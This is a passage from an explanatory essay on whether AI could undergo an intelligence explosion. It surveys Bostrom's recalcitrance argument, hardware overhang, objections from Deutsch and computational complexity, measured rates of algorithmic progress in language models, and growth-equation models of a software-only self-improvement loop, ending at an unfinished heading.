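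To illustrate collective superintelligence, Bostrom imagines a planet with about a million times our population. If one Newton or Einstein appears for every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once, and new ideas would appear very quickly. Phil Goetz, who had criticised Yudkowsky in 2008, objected in the reading group that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton. From four lists of significant advances, he calculated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed poor organisation, which keeps scientists from noticing most of each other's work.

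A physicist in the same discussion thought the problems had become harder. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed little more than a flake on a base with a few wires. Within years, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers without letting the wrong ones touch. Goetz's figures fit either explanation. They may also partly reflect how people compile lists of great discoveries, since a list limited to a few names per decade will show no growth however much science grows.

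Bostrom adds that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. He says they differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach". A speed superintelligence, for example, could spend a thousand subjective years looking for better algorithms and then run them. The distinction between faster and better thinking therefore matters less in practice, if a mind of human quality can find those algorithms.

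### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom describes the speed of the process with a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the effort each further gain requires. The relation between these two and the rate of improvement is true by the definition of recalcitrance, so the substantive question is how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

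Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, and its optimisation power equals its ability. Its ability starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 1 a year.

| As ability rises, recalcitrance | Ability after 1 year | Ability after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| stays constant | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| rises with the square root of ability | 2.25 | 36 |
| rises in proportion to ability | 2 | 11 |
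| rises with the square of ability | 1.7 | 4.6 |

If recalcitrance is constant, ability grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, the extra effort and difficulty cancel out, so ability grows by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance were inversely proportional to ability, ability would reach infinity after one year.

Even the exponential case is not necessarily an explosion. If the initial rate were 1 per century, ability would double in 69 years. Princeton CITP makes the same point with a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but does not make its owner suddenly rich.

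Much depends on how ability is measured, as with the strength of chess programs. Chalmers had noticed that an argument for an explosion can succeed on one scale and fail on the logarithm of that scale. In the first row of the table, recalcitrance is constant on the original scale. But the logarithm of ability rises in a straight line while effort grows exponentially, so on the logarithmic scale recalcitrance rises exponentially. A claim about recalcitrance therefore means little until someone says what the scale measures, such as the time the system takes to complete a particular piece of research.

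Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. One last insight might make the rest of a system work. A machine that had just learned to read well could read the whole internet. Its owners could also buy much more hardware. He concludes that going from human-level to superintelligent machines would probably take between minutes and years, though he cannot rule out decades or longer.

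Grace disagreed in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes on this part of the book, and in the discussion below them. She argued that developers would already have used cheap hardware and plentiful text on the way to human-level AI, so these gains would not still be available when they reached it. She was right about text, since developers now train language models on a large part of the internet from the start. She also thought that a single missing insight rarely holds back a large project, and that Bostrom gave no particular reason to expect one in AI.

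She was also sceptical about what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point beyond which a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. In her example, Google's engineers make searching 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so they make the next improvement only about 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, Google would need tools that helped with nearly everything its staff do. A machine that could replace an engineer would bring it much closer, but the machine would still have to contribute more than all the human engineers working on it.

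A reader commenting on *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a post about a later attempt to refute Bostrom, objected that recalcitrance can't stay constant because real exponential growth always levels off. The reader gave the examples of mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion, which both look exponential at first. These examples also show the limits of the objection, because knowing that growth will stop doesn't tell us how much damage it will do first.

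Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much a mind's thinking improves when it uses that thinking to improve itself, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment. He proposed that each side in the debate write down its assumed curve of returns and say which alternatives were already ruled out by historical evidence. For example, someone who assumes that further improvements get steeply harder would have to explain Moore's law and the growth of hominid brains.

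His paper also considers what larger numbers of minds can do. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won but said he had never put so much effort into a game. The result suggests that even a huge group may not match one much better player, but it is weak evidence about AI systems, which could share their analysis far more fully than the voters could. Yudkowsky left the shape of the curves open. Researchers began to measure such returns for AI software only years later.

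### When software arrives late

Solomonoff and Moravec had expected cheap hardware to bring human-level AI fairly soon. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would happen if the software took much longer.

In his summary of their argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg notes that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and the use of larger datasets, but better software often produced bigger improvements. The authors suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

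Suppose the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years. If the software is ready as soon as a project can afford enough hardware for one human-level AI, there is little spare capacity, and the first AI can't be copied much faster than new hardware appears. If the software takes another twenty years, the same money buys about a thousand times as much. The project could then run a thousand copies immediately, or fewer copies at higher speed. Shulman and Sandberg call this surplus a hardware overhang.

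They concluded that people who expect software to be easy to develop should expect an early explosion that begins gently, while people who expect it to be hard should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg found it difficult to argue coherently for a late, smooth explosion. He thought a sudden explosion would be more dangerous because, after decades of disappointment, society would have little time to prepare.

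A software breakthrough would therefore depend on hardware that other people had spent decades building. The software loop would need no new factories at first, but only because existing ones had already produced so much hardware. The overhang would also be much smaller if the successful software needed most of the computing power available when it arrived. This could happen if the first working method were very wasteful, or if researchers needed enormous experiments to find it. In that case, the breakthrough could come late and still be followed by smooth progress.

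### Could a slow mind run the better algorithm?

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of a mind that differs from ours in quality. His argument starts from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer can run any program another computer can run, given enough time and memory. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he extends this to everything physical objects do, including thinking.

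A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program a computer can run. So if a superintelligence runs a better algorithm, a person could run it as well, only more slowly. Deutsch said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that humans and artificial general intelligences have "the same range". The two differ only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with machines. If this is right, the distinction between faster and better thinking disappears, along with Bostrom's third form of superintelligence.

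One answer is that running an algorithm is different from understanding what it does. The philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle was arguing against machine understanding, but his argument applies just as well to a person who carries out the steps of a superintelligence by hand. The person may not understand anything new, even if the whole arrangement does. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of Deutsch similarly said that the universality of computation leaves out something important about what it means for people to understand something.

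Deutsch also argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can understand. This argument doesn't rely on following rules blindly. In his view, the only obstacles would be shortages of time or memory, which people could overcome with better tools. He considers belief in true explanations that people can never grasp little better than belief in the supernatural.

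This claim is much stronger than the universality of computation and doesn't follow from it. A computer that can run every program may still never find a particular one. The reader's discussion partner in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* also pointed out that no real brain has unlimited memory or can completely erase and reload itself, so "quantitative limitations amount to qualitative limitations". Written notes can make up for some of these limits, but nobody has shown they can make up for all of them.

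The time needed is a more practical problem. By a common estimate, a computer could match the brain with about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce a single second of thought. A computer could do the operations faster, but then the computer would be doing the superhuman thinking.

Deutsch's argument is a strong one against abilities that are new in principle, but it barely applies to those that are new only in practice. Finding the greatest common divisor of two 1,000-digit numbers by factoring them is usually infeasible on any existing computer, while Euclid's method finds it almost instantly. More speed and memory won't be enough for someone who uses the wrong method, unless they also help that person find the right one.

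### The complexity brake and hard problems

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that progress towards human-level AI would run into a "complexity brake". They wrote that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They thought the brain was an extreme case, and that software of human-level intelligence would first require a deep scientific understanding of the brain. By this argument, research would slow down at the point where an intelligence explosion requires it to speed up.

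The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen feared, because it has to fit in the human genome. He estimated that the genome contains about 50 million bytes of information after compression, and argued that the brain's trillions of connections come from repeating a much smaller set of patterns. This limits the length of the genetic instructions, but they could still be hard to understand, because they work only inside a developing body, and a newborn brain then needs years of experience.

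A better answer is that AI doesn't need to copy the brain. Developers have since trained neural networks to write essays and programs without first understanding how people do either. But this approach also limits the speed of self-improvement in another way. The resulting AI system is made of billions of trained numbers, not the readable source code that Yudkowsky had imagined for a seed AI, so it may have to improve its successors by trial and error.

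Earlier in 2011, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel had tried to answer such concerns in IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. It addresses seven possible limits Sandberg had listed, including software complexity, hardware and the need for experiments. On complexity, a defender can say that if human experts understood a system well enough to build it, a machine as able as those experts should understand it well enough to improve it. This argument is stronger for programs people write by hand than for networks they train.

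A different objection comes from computationally hard problems, for which the work seems to grow exponentially with size. In the standard example, a salesman must find the shortest route through a list of cities and back home. With the best known method that has a guaranteed limit on its running time, each extra city roughly doubles the work, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time. Laying out circuits and managing a computer's memory involve problems of this type, so each improvement in an AI's design might take exponentially more computation than the last.

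The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this idea against Chalmers. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly (P ≠ NP). McDermott argued that in that case AI has no extendible method of the sort Chalmers needs. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) agreed about the mathematics but replied that McDermott was wrong to require each improved program to solve ever larger cases of a hard problem quickly and exactly. They argued that an intelligence explosion requires only that programs come to far outperform humans, who can't solve those cases quickly either.

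Exact answers are also rarely necessary. Programs have found a route through 1.9 million of the world's cities and towns that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible route. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence can have large effects. A firm whose forecasts are slightly better than its rivals' may win most of the contracts, even if perfect forecasts would take longer than the age of the universe to compute.

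These answers show that hard problems don't keep AI at the human level, but not that a long series of large gains is available. No future algorithm can shorten that tour by more than 0.05%, so route planning on that map now has nearly as little room for improvement as sorting. Nobody has a comparable figure for how far today's learning algorithms are from the best possible ones.

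## 2013 to 2026: how much algorithms have improved, measured

Several groups have measured progress in AI's learning algorithms by how much compute it saves. A method that needs a quarter of the compute to reach last year's score has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. With the same compute as before, it gets the score the old method would have reached with four times as much. Effective compute is the compute a developer uses multiplied by this gain. This calculation works well only if the gain is the same for large training runs as for small ones, and for the biggest gains it probably isn't.

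Researchers usually score a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word in text it was not trained on.

In a 2013 report for MIRI, Katja Grace compared how much better hardware and better algorithms had contributed to progress in six domains, including chess, factoring and machine learning. She found that algorithms had typically contributed about 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware.

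*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several later studies. One compared programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Programs from 2019 running on computers from around 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms and found that, for inputs of a million items, between 30% and 43% had improved faster than hardware, while many others had stagnated. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known image-recognition networks and found that matching the best system of 2012 took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means efficiency improved about 1.7 times a year.

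### From three times a year to sixty

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to them. In its simplest form, it is:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a model, and D is the amount of text it learns from. Increasing either one lowers the loss. Ho and colleagues represented better algorithms by assuming that each passing year has the same effect as enlarging N and D by fixed percentages, which they estimated from the data. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so the two percentages together give the yearly saving in compute. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from about 5.3 down to 1.8 times a year. Increases in compute improved the models more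 than better algorithms did.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates that nearly agree. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that algorithms improve about 4-fold a year, and a study of falling prices estimated about 3-fold. Their agreement is limited evidence, because the first is an insider's guess and the second measures the price of using models, which may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train them.

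The formula also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, now calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit can't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger size. Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of his paper's estimate.

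His current best guess is nevertheless higher, at 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate covers the whole training process, including post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list his estimate alongside one of 3.5 times a year, which they credit to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). Ho's table gives that paper's estimate as 3 times a year, with an interval from 2 to 40.

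At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate comes from drawing a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach each level of capability, to see how fast the required compute falls. Such lines often rest on only a few models. Ho gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million times a year (5¹²).

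Matching an existing model's performance can also be much easier than reaching it first. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. An intelligence explosion depends on progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to learn from, so figures that include distillation overstate the relevant progress.

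### The cost of one old model

One measure of algorithmic progress is the time needed to train a model to the same loss as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues write in a footnote that better algorithms cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. They give no source for the figure.

Willison (2026) quotes a similar calculation in dollars. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a small open project now trains a slightly better model for about $73. Part of this 600-fold fall comes from cheaper hardware, and "better" means a higher score on 22 tests, not a lower loss. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that a dollar bought about 11 times as much computing in 2024 as in 2019. Dividing 600 by 11 leaves a factor of about 55, or 1.8 times a year, for better algorithms, better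 training text and fuller use of the chips.

Gundlach also analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss. Everyone uses the same text and eight H100 chips, and the fastest run wins. The winning entries have become about 30 times faster, almost entirely because they need fewer calculations. Gundlach spreads this gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets an improvement of 1.6 times a year. But the contest began only in 2024, and over those two years or so the rate is more than five times a year. The higher figure probably overstates the rate of progress, because contestants could start by adopting methods that researchers had published since 2019.

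Some of the contest's tricks are unlikely to work on larger models, but others do work. METR (2026) gives the example of Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers have since used for the frontier-scale models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

When Gundlach also counts better training text, he puts the total gain since 2019 at about 300 times, or 2.2 times a year. He attributes much of this to how developers use text. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same collection about ten times over, while later copies were trained once on a larger collection. He suspects that better text alone, with the amount unchanged, would account for a factor of only 2 to 4.

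| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | GPT-2-sized models on fixed text, 2019–2026 | 1.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Reaching GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The whole training process | 3 or 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | The whole training process | 10 |
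| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

Over ten years, 1.6 times a year compounds to a factor of about 110, and 10 times a year compounds to ten billion. Ho finds the higher rate hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10 times a year it would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs are not very different.

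### Taking the improvements out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the changes that could explain such large numbers. They began with a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In each experiment, called an ablation, they replaced one modern part with an older one, retuned the size of the model's learning steps, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

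| What the newer part changes | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| How the network rescales its signals | 1.87 |
| The rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| How the model represents word order | 1.44 |
| The formula inside each layer | 1.17 |
| How the learning step shrinks during training | under 1.05 |

These gains are all small, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. When the team restored four older parts at once, the newer parts turned out to be worth a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in the Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Removing one part at a time therefore exaggerates what that part contributed.

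They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. At this small scale, the entire change from LSTM to modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better text, better ways of splitting it into pieces, and networks that use only some of their parts at a time brings the total to about 76-fold. The data of Ho and colleagues had implied about 22,000-fold over the same period, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

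### A lead that grows

The team found the missing factor when it trained models of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

This follows from their fitted curves, in which part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and can't be removed by training. The rest is proportional to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute. Moving from the easy target to the harder one takes the transformer about 27 times as much compute and the LSTM about 98 times as much. In general, the compute the LSTM needs grows as the transformer's to the power of 1.4, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's by about 2.4.

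Sorting showed the same pattern more strongly. The number of steps insertion sort takes grows almost as the square of the number mergesort takes, so the power is close to 2.

The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, a recipe now named after the team's model, Chinchilla. The two recipes give nearly the same result over the range that Kaplan's team tested, but the new one does better above it, and by 2023 its advantage had reached a factor of 3.7. Kaplan's team erred partly because their models were small, so the evidence for the better recipe depended on larger experiments.

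Extended to the typical training run of a notable model in 2023, about 10²² calculations, the curves give a total gain of 3,360 since 2012:

352 (from LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (the Chinchilla recipe) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because gains multiply, counting doublings is a fair way to divide the credit. The two scale-dependent changes account for 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings (88%).

At that size, the gain averages 2.1 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as 2.5 times a year at the frontier and 1.5 at small scale, and Gundlach gives 1.58 for models trained with 10¹⁸ calculations. At 10¹⁶ calculations, algorithms could have improved only 20-fold over the whole period. Moore's law implies a 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years, so for very small models, hardware may have improved faster than algorithms.

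The exact total is very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight older chips, and the team applied the curves to training runs tens of thousands of times larger than the largest experiment. Even with the curves held fixed at a point the team had measured, changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well but have put little such effort into LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The two changes still account for most of the measured gain across the range the team tried.

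Ho adds that AI systems have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that, but he thinks better data probably can. He believes both matter.

### Progress without an invention

A lead that grows with scale also means that there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Suppose developers stop inventing anything and only train ever larger models of the same modern design. Their algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, because more compute keeps extending the lead, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

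Someone who learned mergesort once and then sorted larger piles every year would likewise appear to make rapid progress when measured against insertion sort.

Most of the measured gain may therefore have come from using two ideas at growing scale. If so, researchers who extrapolate the trend to the self-contained loop, where hardware is fixed, would be counting on gains that depended on buying more hardware.

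Without the transformer, a developer at 2023 scale would have needed 352 times as much compute for the same result, so the gain can't be credited to hardware alone. Training budgets were growing about fourfold a year, and it would have taken more than four years of that growth to make up the difference. This is a measured example of the kind of saving that made mergesort impressive. But the saving is finite, so enough money and time could in principle have made up for it. That makes it weaker evidence that better algorithms create new abilities than Euclid's method is, since no budget could match the advantage of Euclid's method.

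Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show how better algorithms could depend on hardware:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose capability is the smaller of A, the quality of the algorithms, and T, training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. An AI system that did a century of algorithm research in a week would then have to wait for more chips before it could use most of that research. Whitfill and colleagues assume a similar dependence in their forecasts, where investment in compute produces better algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only loop, so the forecasts aren't evidence against one.

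Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reply, which is that developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would use it well. With hardware fixed, they would look for different ones, as academic researchers with small budgets already do. The speedrun gives this some support, since contestants who could not make their models larger still found a 30-fold gain. But they were trying to match a small model from 2019, for which better methods were already available, while a loop at the frontier would have to find its own. Gundlach also expects such contests to reach a limit eventually.

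### What shows up in small experiments

A related problem is how to recognise a scale-dependent improvement before paying for a large training run. Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied this in a review and a small test, which Josephson describes for Epoch AI. They divided advances into those that help models of every size and those that help only large ones.

They then built a smaller GPT-2, with 165 million parameters, and added improvements to it. Three advances of the first kind together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. One rescales the network's signals, another represents word order better, and the third, FlashAttention, moves data around the chip more efficiently. By comparison, published estimates put the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times in large models. Josephson suggests that advances of the second kind may account for about 99% of the total gain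 so far.

He gives multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, as an example of an advance that looked unpromising. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on models that had enough memory, and it seemed to do little. It later became important in large models. In Josephson's test it gave no gain in training compute, so its value would not appear in most of the figures above at any scale.

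The test is weaker than the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, because Josephson's team used only one model size and relied partly on the literature to decide which advances needed scale. Still, both teams found that the improvements they could measure on small models were modest.

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research organisation Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though very few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains without a full-sized run. If so, an AI system improving its own software would need far more than a handful of chips, though not a frontier run for every idea.

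The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how much a laboratory can do with fewer chips. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But according to Josephson, DeepSeek benefited most from methods that work best in large models.

### When a new ability counts as extra compute

All these figures measure doing the same thing with less compute. They can also record a method that lets a model do something new, but only as the amount of compute the old method would have needed to match it. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two 100-digit binary numbers would have a compute-equivalent gain of about 10²⁸ over factoring them first. A table of gains could include that number, but it wouldn't show that nobody could ever buy that much compute.

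Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that this improved results on tests of mathematics and science about as much as 10 times the pre-training compute would have. At the rate training budgets were growing, developers would have had that much more compute in less than two years, so reasoning seems to have brought the gains on those tests forward by less than two years. The estimate leaves out the much greater compute that a reasoning model uses for each answer. It is also weak evidence about longer tasks, such as a research project, where a model that can't check and revise its work might fail however large it is.

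If an old method stops improving at some level, no amount of compute brings it up to a new method that passes that level, so the gain is infinite or, as Gundlach and colleagues put it, undefined. The clearest possible example of a new ability would therefore be missing from the data. Because the measure can register only reductions in the compute needed for old abilities, a rate of 3 or 10 times a year can't show that algorithms have produced nothing else.

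Other advances have little effect on measured efficiency. Training a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without making pre-training any more efficient. Some changes to the network stop large training runs from failing but barely reduce the number of calculations.

The new abilities may depend on scale. Ho thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. If so, someone who had the idea in 2019 and tested it properly would have had good reason to give up.

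## 2023 to 2025: models of software improving software

The measured progress in algorithms came from human researchers whose numbers and compute grew every year. In a software-only loop, AI systems would do this work instead, with no added compute. Several researchers used an equation from the economics of growth to work out whether such a loop would speed up or slow down.

Tom Davidson built a forerunner of these models in 2023, in a report for Open Philanthropy. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that his model ranks all AI systems on a single scale, the effective compute it takes to train them. One of the main questions is how much more compute it takes to train an AI that can do all the work in the economy than one that can do a fifth of it. Software is only one part of the model, which also covers spending on chips and research into better ones.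 In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways to estimate how much progress a given amount of research brings, and applied them to several kinds of software. Later models of the loop rely heavily on their estimates.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published his equation for the growth of ideas in 1995, to describe how research raises productivity in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it reads:

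Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, Ȧ is the speed at which it grows, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, so a larger β means that the next 1% gain in efficiency takes more research.

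Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

As long as the researchers are human, better software doesn't increase their number, so the growth rate falls unless someone hires more of them. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The number that can run at once is the stock of compute, C, times the efficiency of the software, so in suitable units L = CA. The growth rate becomes:

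Ȧ/A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

C is fixed, so only the last term can change. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and A reaches infinity in finite time. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential. The loop therefore accelerates only if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Good's argument lacked this premise, and writing it as r > 1 lets researchers compare it with data.

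Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses λ = 1 and an assumed first doubling time of one month.

| r | Time per doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (1,000 times as efficient) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.7 months |

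At r = 2, the equation reaches infinity after about 3.4 months, almost as soon as the tenth doubling is over.

The ratio r is also fairly easy to estimate in principle. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. If effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles three times in the same period, r is 3. Data on human researchers can be used to estimate r, provided that AI researchers face the same difficulties.

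Notation varies. Some papers use r for the exponent of A, so an r of 0.5 may mean different things in different papers. Others write φ for 1 − β and state the same threshold for acceleration as φ + λ > 1.

### Estimating r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson start from the point when AI systems can do every task in AI software research. They point out that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect this to rise to millions within a few years. But the first such systems might be very inefficient. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency, which they think is doubling about every six months, might double every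 month or two after full automation.

For what happens next they needed r, and most of their figures came from Epoch AI, where Erdil and his co-authors worked.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning from less data | 1.6 |
| Checking whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
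| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, where the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is their own very rough estimate. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large inputs, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Few of those people were trying to invent better algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of the effort that went into improving them.

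These figures describe gains in efficiency. Eth and Davidson thought that post-training and new capabilities might each double r, so they estimated a range of 1 to 4. They then lowered this to 0.5 to 2, which spans the threshold, because the historical gains came while researchers' hardware for experiments was also growing.

Even below the threshold, progress could be fast for a while. At r = 0.7, with a first doubling that takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months or so. This has been roughly compared to a year of improvement in frontier AI today, from software and hardware together.

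Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for hardware, or about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. By this measure, a doubling of research has produced more progress in chips than in software. If those estimates are right, the case for a software-only loop depends on how quickly people or AI systems can put new algorithms to use without having to build a factory, rather than on greater progress per doubling of research.

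Just over four months later, Davidson and Tom Houlden replaced the range of 0.5 to 2 with a central estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from a figure for image recognition and adjusted it five times.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes smarter models possible | 2.8 |
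| Post-training improves models further | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger scales | 1.7 |
| The easier ideas run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The fifth row adjusts r for gains that depend on scale. The efficiency of image recognition doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of performance, but every 9 months when measured by Epoch's method. Forethought considers the slower rate a better guide to progress at a fixed scale, so it multiplies r by 9/16.

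The final r is sensitive to each of these steps. For the second row, Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2, a figure between the 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would lower the final r to 1.0. For the fifth row, the ablation experiments on language models now offer some evidence. Cunningham and colleagues give yearly rates of 2.5 at the frontier and 1.5 at small scale. Measured in doublings, progress at small scale was therefore 44% as fast as at the frontier, compared with the 56% (9/16) used in that row. Using 44% would lower the final r to about 0.9.

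To allow for error, Forethought lets r range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, with equal ratios equally likely. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is the basis for its statement that progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate. If the range had the same width but were centred on 0.9, the chance would be 45%. Because the probability depends on the centre and width chosen for the range, it is best read as a judgement that r could easily be on either side of 1.

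### How fast and how far

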